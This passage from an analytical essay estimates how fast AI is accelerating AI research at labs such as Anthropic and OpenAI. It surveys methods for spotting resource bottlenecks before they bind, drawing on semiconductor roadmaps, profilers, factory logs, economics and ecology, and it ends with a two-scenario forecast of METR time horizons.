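- Each doubling must also more than double the ceiling that human-only tasks impose.

Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each advance takes more research than the one before, and smaller gains would not be enough to support the next round of research. In the long run, whichever return is lower limits the rate of progress, as the scarcer nutrient limits growth in the barley table.

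Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of research produces 1.07 doublings of automated labour (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the human ceiling (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, and the efficiency condition is the tighter one in 80 per cent of simulations. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Published estimates of that speed differ about tenfold.

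In the paper's terms, capability has slack and efficiency is close to binding. But the capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, which cover tasks with checkable answers. If horizons on real research grew a third as fast, the capability estimate would fall from 3.45 to about 1.15, and capability would be nearly as tight as efficiency. The model also leaves out the compute for experiments and training runs. The 49 per cent therefore assumes that neither becomes a bottleneck, so the overall chance of continued acceleration must be lower.

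### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

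Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The measure covers well-specified tasks, so it would miss a bottleneck in choosing problems. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

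METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck applies to the next year.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the steps of this argument. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

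1. Ability depends on better algorithms and on training compute. If algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps 10 times.

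This agrees with the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that their own speed-up is about 12 times. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. If that elasticity were 0.5 and experiment compute had stayed the same, no increase in labour could have more than doubled the pace at which researchers improve algorithms. A large acceleration without extra experiments would therefore be good evidence that labour can replace them.

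Experiment compute probably grew too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. The argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To make that progress 2.5 times as fast with a fixed amount of research compute, AI would have to make labour 5.3 times as productive. If research compute grew in step with labour, AI would only have to make labour 2.5 times as productive. In that second case, AI would account for only 55 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to it, or 44 per cent of the whole acceleration instead of 80.

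METR excluded training compute as the cause, but research compute is a separate question. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The share that went to experiments is not public.

According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli concedes that the even split rests on a weak assumption, that extra compute costs the same however much a lab buys. If the price climbs steeply, the lab buys less and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Chip rents rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, so AI's share is probably somewhat above 44 per cent. Either way, part of the acceleration seems to depend on a supply of chips that cannot grow fourfold a year for much longer.

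### What OpenAI's records add

OpenAI's September report gives more detailed figures on its researchers' use of agents. Total agent running time was less than total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

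Those are inputs, while success rates are closer to a measure of results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents complete tasks without human help. The last two columns of this table apply Amdahl's law, assuming that a success takes no human time and a failure saves none.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March | Success in October | Implied speed-up in March | Implied speed-up in October |
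|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.3× | 1.9× |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.1× | 1.5× |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but the implied speed-ups are far below Cotra's 10. These speed-ups are probably too low, because an agent that needs one correction can still save hours. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours. But the table leaves out the time spent checking an agent's work, which would reduce the speed-ups. Anthropic may be further ahead, or its researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

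By the same formula, an increase in the success rate from 46 to 56 per cent would raise the speed-up from 1.9 to 2.3, while an increase from 80 to 90 per cent would raise it from 5 to 10. Steady gains in success can therefore produce a sudden acceleration, until some other step takes up most of the time.

The number of experiments per experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. We would expect this if labour had been holding experiments back, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. The rise could come from agents, chips or both, so, like the Anthropic data, it doesn't separate the effects of labour and computing power.

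Fixing faults in research software has become less of a bottleneck at OpenAI because agents are now good at it. Researchers post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. Several teams report falling attendance at their help sessions, and one has stopped holding them.

Measures such as lines of code mostly cover the part of the work that AI has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Lines of code would keep rising even if the tenth of the work that AI hasn't sped up had already stopped overall progress.

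### Does "no bottleneck observed" mean that none is near?

A bottleneck has probably moved already. Barlark quotes one researcher at Anthropic as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. This matches the row in this section's first table where AI does its part 10 times faster and the work that used to take a tenth of the time takes more than half. METR's conclusion can still be right, but only if labs keep buying chips, which can let them keep accelerating while compute is scarce.

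The pace of progress alone would provide almost no evidence about limits that have not yet begun to constrain it. METR had better evidence, since its staff looked at Anthropic's inputs and questioned the people who use them. METR's staff were more likely to notice a limit six months away than one three years away, because the people using those inputs run into queues and delays before growth stops.

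A calculation with invented numbers shows how useful this is. Suppose someone gives a 25 per cent chance that a serious limit binds within a year, 25 per cent that it binds in the second year, and 50 per cent that it binds later or never. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would notice signs of the limit 70 per cent of the time if it were going to bind within a year and 20 per cent of the time if it were going to bind in the second year. Otherwise, it would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time.

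| When the limit binds | Chance before the investigation | Chance after it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 25% | 10% |
| In the second year | 25% | 28% |
| Later or never | 50% | 62% |

Finding nothing cuts the risk for the coming year by more than half but slightly raises the risk for the second year. METR's finding is therefore a good reason to expect fast progress through most of 2027, but it gives little support for extending the trend to 2029.

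Outsiders cannot improve much on the invented numbers. Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, along with METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers don't know how much slack METR found in each input. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to see how labs allocate their compute. Figures for research compute would show how much of the acceleration came from extra chips.

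## How could forecasters detect a limit before it binds?

Studying a company's inputs, as METR did at Anthropic, is more likely to expose a limit than reading a chart of scores. Forecasters can also study inputs with other methods, some borrowed from software engineering, manufacturing, economics and ecology. These methods need different kinds of data and have different weaknesses.

### List every input with its lead time

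The simplest method is to list the inputs that a trend depends on and record three numbers for each: how far output could grow today before the input ran short, how fast its supply is growing, and its lead time. The formula used to date the kink in the two-input example then gives the years until each input binds. Subtracting the lead time gives the deadline for ordering more.

Suppose output grows fourfold a year and depends on three inputs, with invented figures.

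| Input | Output it allows, compared with today's | Supply growth per year | Lead time (years) | Binds in (years) | Time left to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20× | 1.1× | 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 years |
| Power | 10× | 1.5× | 3 | 2.3 | 8 months late |
| Chips | 5× | 2.5× | 2 | 3.4 | 1.4 years |

Chips have the smallest surplus but run short last because their supply grows fastest. Reviewers and power run short at about the same time, but only power is already an emergency.

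Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030 are an inventory of this kind. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would fill in the missing entries for research inside AI companies, such as how a company divides its computing power and how its researchers spend their time. They think outsiders could start estimating headcount and the division of computing power from public sources.

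The chip industry kept a detailed inventory of the limits it expected. In the tables of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a white cell meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of a manufacturable one. Engineers called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The roadmap warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as certain, whatever its colour.

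The colours had two faults as a warning system. Red covered both values that the industry expected to reach late and values that it expected never to reach, without distinguishing them. The dates were also unreliable. The 1999 edition warned that a wall at 100 nanometres could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003. Manufacturers shrank past 100 nanometres anyway, and ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) scheduled 90 nanometres for the following year.

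Meanwhile, the clock-speed forecast rose shortly before it failed. The 2003 edition, published a year before Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz chip, raised the projection for 2016 from 28.8 gigahertz to 39.7 and projected 53.2 for 2018. One reason may be that the headline tables also served, according to the 2001 edition, as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

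Forecasters could have found the problem with simple arithmetic by checking the tables' rows against one another. The tables projected that between 2003 and 2018 clock speed would rise 18-fold and voltage would fall from 1.2 to 0.7 volts, which together multiply switching power by about 6 for a given capacitance. Features would shrink about 5.6-fold on a chip of constant size. The chip would then hold about 31 times as many gates, each with 1/5.6 of the capacitance, so total capacitance would grow 5.6-fold. Power should therefore have risen about 34-fold, but the tables allowed it only to double, from 149 to 300 watts. Designers could have closed part of this 17-fold gap by leaving most gates idle, but hardly all of it.

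An inventory also describes only one technical approach, and that approach can change. IRDS (2023), the roadmap's successor, credits graphics processors with returning performance to its historical trend after the power limit.

### Work out what no design could exceed

A forecaster can also look for a ceiling that does not depend on anyone's plans because it is set by a law of physics or by a stock that someone can count. The forecaster writes the formula for the ceiling, puts in the best values anyone could achieve, and divides the result by the growth rate to estimate when growth would reach it.

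Epoch AI calculated, for example, that the delay in communication between chips would cap training runs at between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. Runs that grow fourfold a year from 5e25 FLOP in mid-2024 would reach the lower figure in mid-2032 and the higher one at the end of 2034. These figures depend mostly on current engineering, although the speed of light also limits how fast signals can travel. Epoch AI mentions that developers could get past the cap with a different network layout, faster communication, or processing more data in each batch than is now efficient.

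The lithography forecasts went wrong in the same way, because two of the three numbers in their formula described current practice. Forecasters can guard against this by recalculating the limit with the best result from any laboratory instead of the usual factory value. If the limit moves a lot, it is something engineers can work on. If it hardly moves, as with leakage in transistors, forecasters should take it seriously. When the limit is a counted stock, they can check whether the count has grown over time. Known zinc reserves kept growing as companies looked for more, and so did estimates of usable text.

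### Split the trend and look for reserves

A trend often combines several sources of growth. Forecasters can look for limits by separating these sources and checking which ones can run out. Two that can are catch-up growth in reinforcement learning and AI developers' rising share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's forecast that a training run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts relies on three power savings.

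| Source of the saving | Factor by 2030 | Does it renew itself? |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 4 | Yes, by about 1.28 times a year since 2010 |
| Numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 2 | No, each halving happens once |
| Longer training runs | 3 | No, Epoch AI doubted that runs would exceed a year |

Two of the three savings, longer runs and the 8-bit saving, are reserves that together cut power by a factor of 6. If runs don't get longer, the 2030 run needs 17 gigawatts. Without the 8-bit saving as well, it needs 34 gigawatts, which exceeds the study's forecast of 30 gigawatts available for all American AI. Since training runs had settled at about two months by 2025, the power forecast was more fragile than its central estimate suggested.

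Forecasting AI progress by component requires a record of each component, which developers often keep secret. The method typically fails by missing a component that does not exist yet. A forecaster in 2023 could have split progress into chips, data and algorithms and found pretraining close to its useful limit, but left out reasoning models. Forecasts made in 2025 did include reasoning models, but predicted that their room for improvement would run out sooner than it did.

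### Relax the bottleneck on a small scale

Staff at Rothamsted learned how much phosphorus barley needs by giving it all the nitrogen it could use. Programmers have automated a similar experiment. An ordinary profiler reports where a program spends its time, but speeding up the slowest part may achieve nothing. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) illustrates this with a program that runs two functions side by side, one taking about 6.7 seconds and the other 6.4. The profiler shows each using roughly half the time, but deleting the longer one would make the program only 4.5 per cent faster, because it would still have to wait for the other.

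Coz finds the effect of speeding up a line of code without making anything faster. Whenever the chosen line runs, Coz briefly pauses everything else. Suppose it pauses the shorter function for a tenth of the time the longer one runs, or 0.67 seconds in all. The shorter function now finishes after 7.07 seconds. Subtracting the 0.67 seconds of pauses gives 6.4, which is how long the program would take if the longer function were 10 per cent faster.

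A plot of the program's speed against the size of these virtual speed-ups rises and then goes flat. The point where it flattens shows how much time can be saved before the next bottleneck limits the program, here 0.3 seconds. In a program this small, a programmer could get the same number by subtracting one function's time from the other's, but Curtsinger and Berger consider such predictions nearly impossible for large applications.

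Curtsinger and Berger used their profiler, Coz, to make the SQLite database 25 per cent faster by changing three functions that took up 0.15 per cent of its running time according to a standard profiler. Coz also predicted that speeding those functions up much further would slow the program down, because its parts would interfere with one another. With an image-search program, they repeated the experiment three times, moving processing threads to whichever stage had become the bottleneck, and made the program 21 per cent faster with the same number of threads. Coz tests randomly chosen lines of code repeatedly, since a line that makes no difference early in a run can matter later. Repeated testing would also have helped agronomists who had dismissed old phosphate.

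Forecasters could borrow a method from factories that finds bottlenecks without any experiment. *Shifting Bottleneck Detection* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2002) simulates a line of four machines and finds the bottleneck using only a log of when each machine was working, under repair or waiting. At any moment, the bottleneck is the machine that has been busy longest without interruption, since it is most likely to be keeping others idle.

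| Machine | Share of time busy | Share of time as a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 23% |
| 3 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | 80% | 23% |

The last column adds up to more than 100 per cent because two machines count as bottlenecks while the bottleneck shifts from one to the other. Machine 3 is clearly the main bottleneck, and machine 1 comes second. Machine 1 is no busier than machines 2 and 4, so a forecaster can use the log to get a ranking that average use would miss. In a later simulation, *Bottleneck detection in high-variety make-to-order shops with complex routings*, the share of time a machine was busy identified momentary bottlenecks best but fluctuated too much, and the uninterrupted busy period worked better in practice. For factories without such a log, AllAboutLean's *Mathematically Accurate Bottleneck Detection 2* recommends walking the factory floor. METR took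 a similar approach when it conducted interviews at Anthropic.

### A trial for AI research

An AI company could run the barley experiment on its own research teams. It would randomly divide 40 comparable teams into four groups. For three months, one group would get four times its usual computing power, another would get four times the labour (staff and AI agents), another would get both, and the last would carry on as before. Judges who don't know which team did what would then score the results.

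Suppose computing power holds the teams at an output of 1, labour would allow 1.5, and some third input, such as the judgement of senior researchers, would allow 2.5. If the inputs cannot replace one another, the company would see this:

| Group | Compute allows | Labour allows | Judgement allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Four times the compute | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
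| Four times the labour | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The company can observe only the last column, but that column shows that compute binds now, that labour will bind next after a rise of 50 per cent, and that something else stops output at 2.5. If compute grows fourfold a year and labour 1.5-fold, labour will bind in about five months. If agents increase labour as fast as compute grows and judgement doesn't grow, judgement will bind in about eight months.

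Few companies have spare chips for such a trial, but they could copy Coz and slow down everything else. A team with its usual compute, half its usual labour and half its usual access to senior researchers has its inputs in the same proportions as a team with twice the compute. In the example, its output would be 0.75. Doubling that gives 1.5, the correct output for a team with twice the compute. This works only if halving every input halves output, which may not be true for small teams.

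The results would be noisy. If output typically varies by half between teams, the difference between two groups of ten teams has a standard error of about 22 per cent. A trial of that size would probably detect a 50 per cent gain but not a 20 per cent gain. Longer trials would help, but the bottleneck may move before they end. Chan and colleagues also recommend randomised trials, though theirs would compare people with AI systems. They warn that such trials take much more effort than surveys.

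A bigger problem is that a few teams can borrow things that a whole company cannot. If ten of 40 teams get extra chips, they can find a senior colleague with an hour to spare, but if all 40 got them, that colleague would have no time left. A trial with ten teams would therefore make senior colleagues' time look more plentiful than it is. Utilities could have avoided some of their trouble by running one very large turbine for several years before ordering more, as they had done before the war, but that test would not have shown that demand was about to slow.

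### Use the places where the limit already binds

Economists have studied hidden constraints in markets where prices don't balance supply and demand. If sellers have 100 houses and buyers want 80, then 80 are sold, and you can't tell from that number how many houses were for sale. Sales equal the smaller of supply and demand, which is called the short-side rule and has the same form as Y = min(A, B). *The Asymptotic Properties of a Maximum Likelihood Estimator for a Model* (Hartley and Mallela, 1977) works out the statistical properties of estimates based on this rule.

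Price changes help show whether supply or demand is limiting sales. Jaffee and Fair's *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (1972) presents four methods that differ mainly in how they use information about prices. The basic idea is that a rising price suggests buyers want more than sellers have, so sales equal supply. A falling price suggests excess supply, so sales equal demand.

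| Quarter | Chips rented | Price | Side that sets the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Falling | Demand |
| 2 | 100 | Falling | Demand |
| 3 | 120 | Falling | Demand |
| 4 | 135 | Rising | Supply |
| 5 | 145 | Rising | Supply |
| 6 | 155 | Rising | Supply |

Demand grew by 20 a quarter and supply by 10. Extending the supply line backwards gives 105, 115 and 125 for the first three quarters, so the surplus shrank from 25 to 15 to 5 while rentals rose steadily.

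The analyst can do this only after quarter 4, because before then there are no observations on the supply line to fit. The method is most useful when a shortage has occurred and ended before, or has already begun elsewhere.

Ecologists use the second possibility. Many things can limit the number of fish in a stream, so an average across streams mixes their effects. Suppose ten streams have poor habitat, which allows 10 fish, and ten have good habitat, which allows 20. Within each group, water temperature separately allows 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 fish. From poor to good habitat, the average count rises 63 per cent, from 8.8 to 14.3, while the highest count doubles from 10 to 20. Only the upper edge of the data shows the effect of habitat when nothing else is limiting the fish.

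Quantile regression fits a line near the upper edge of the data, such as one with 90 or 95 per cent of the observations below it. *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles* (Cade, Terrell and Schroeder, 1999) reports two applications in which limiting factors had larger effects at the upper edge than on the average.

Forecasters could compare the abilities of several hundred AI models with the computing power used to train them. The best results at each level of compute would show roughly what that compute allows with good data and methods. If those results leveled off among the largest models, something other than compute would be holding them back. But few models are that large, so a single one that had seen the test questions in training could hide the plateau. The comparison also can't show what happens at scales nobody has tried.

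### Watch what it costs to keep the trend going

A trend can continue at the same pace while people work much harder to maintain it, as whalers did by using bigger boats. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed had grown by about 7 per cent a year.

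Rising effort shows that a trend is getting harder to sustain, but it doesn't show when the trend will end. Suppose chip research employs 2 per cent of the world's suitable engineers, and the number of suitable engineers grows by 3 per cent a year. If the number employed in chip research grew by 7 per cent a year, it would take about a century to employ them all, but at 50 per cent a year it would take about ten years. Forecasters therefore need to know the size of the pool as well as how fast effort is growing.

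Forward prices, which buyers and sellers agree now for delivery later, can show when traders expect a shortage. If new chips offer 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, renting one of today's chips a year from now should cost about 77 per cent of today's rate. A forward price equal to today's rate would mean that traders expect scarcity to make the rental 30 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise be. Forward prices are only as reliable as traders' estimates of supply.

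A growing queue can also be an early sign of a limit. If a factory delivers 10 transformers a month and has orders for 120, a new customer waits a year. If new orders then arrive at 13 a month, after a year the backlog is 156 and the wait is almost 16 months. During that year, customers who ordered earlier still receive their transformers on time, so the longer wait doesn't show in the trend in new data centres until later.

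But the longest queue may not be at the bottleneck. Roser and colleagues point out that when a factory receives more parts than it can process, every queue ahead of the bottleneck fills to its maximum. Customers may also join several queues at once, as power developers do when they file grid connection requests that they later withdraw.

### Which methods would have worked?

The table shows how each method did on three limits that arrived: heat in processors, the stall in steam power stations, and the collapse of whale stocks. It uses whale stocks in place of the global limits in the world models, because none of those has clearly arrived. The last column counts alarms about limits that did not arrive when expected, or at all.

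| Method | Processor heat | Power stations | Whales | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Partly | Perhaps | Yes | 2 (100-nanometre wall, farmland by 2000) |
| Physical bounds and counted stocks | Yes | No | Yes | 5 (optical lithography, metals, British coal, uranium, world oil) |
| Splitting the trend | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Small-scale trial | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Short side and upper edge | No | Perhaps | No | 0 |
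| Signs of strain | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 (silicon for solar panels, chip research) |

The inventory is rated only "partly" for processors because the roadmap listed power as a limit, but its clock speeds did not account for it. Thermodynamics would not have predicted where power stations stalled, since the theoretical limit on efficiency was about 48 per cent and the industry stalled at 33 per cent. Statistics would have missed the heat limit because desktop processors had not yet reached it.

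Splitting the trend into components looks best, with three successes and no false alarms, but hindsight inflates that score because we now know that the length of pipeline stages and the size of turbines were the components to watch. In AI, where nobody knew which component to watch, the same method produced the premature forecasts about reinforcement learning. The zeros for trials and statistics also mean little, because hardly anyone used those methods to look for limits in these cases.

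The nine false alarms in the table give a starting point for estimating how often warnings prove right. Six other warnings were correct: Borkar's about heat, the 1955 engineers' about steam plants, Hubbert's about American oil, those of California's officials about air conditioning and midday solar power, and the whalers' falling yields. That makes six out of 15, or 40 per cent. People remember spectacular cases better than dull ones, so the true rate for well-argued warnings could easily be half that or somewhat higher.

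### A forecast with two scenarios

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict METR's time horizon for the end of 2028, starting from 27 hours in November 2026. The limit they name is the share of the world's AI computing power that the leading developers can take.

- **The trend holds.** World supply grows 3.3-fold a year and the developers' computing power fourfold. Their share rises from 25 per cent at the end of 2025 and would not reach 60 per cent until 2030. Time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.
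- **The limit binds.** World supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the developers' share reaches a ceiling of about 60 per cent at the end of 2027. Cloud companies then spend no more than their cash flow allows, and horizons double every 11 months.

| Date | Horizon if the trend holds (hours) | Horizon if the limit binds (hours) | Share of compute if the trend holds | Share of compute if the limit binds |
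|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 33 | 33 | 30% | 40% |
| Mid-2027 | 104 | 104 | 33% | 51% |
| End of 2027 | 330 | 330 | 37% | 60% |
| Mid-2028 | 1,050 | 480 | 40% | 60% |
| End of 2028 | 3,300 | 700 | 45% | 60% |

Using the 40 per cent above, the forecast for the end of 2028 is a 60 per cent chance of about 3,300 hours and a 40 per cent chance of about 700. The forecaster should publish both numbers, because their weighted average, about 2,300 hours, is not the expected result in either scenario.

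In mid-2027 METR might report a horizon of 104 hours, exactly on trend. Both scenarios predict that number, so the chance that the limit binds stays at 40 per cent. An estimate of the developers' share is much more informative. Suppose such estimates typically miss by about 8 percentage points. An estimate above 42 per cent would then be 86 per cent likely if the limit is going to bind and 14 per cent likely if it isn't. After seeing one, the forecaster calculates

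chance the limit binds = (0.40 × 0.86) / (0.40 × 0.86 + 0.60 × 0.14) = 80 per cent

An estimate below 42 per cent would reduce the chance to 10 per cent. The horizons themselves would not differ by a factor of two until about June 2028, nearly a year later.

Even the earlier warning leaves only six months before the limit binds, while a large data centre takes about two years to build. A developer who wanted more notice could use the share at the end of 2026, but the scenarios differ by only 10 percentage points then. An estimate above 35 per cent would raise the chance from 40 per cent to only 64 per cent.

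Both scenarios could also be wrong. High prices might bring out new supply just as the developers' share peaks, as they did with silicon, or better algorithms might make up for the missing chips. The forecaster could set aside 10 per cent for such outcomes, divide the rest 60 to 40 as before, and assume that a high and a low share are equally likely if one of these outcomes occurs. A mid-2027 estimate above 42 per cent would then raise the chance that the limit binds to 71 per cent instead of 80.
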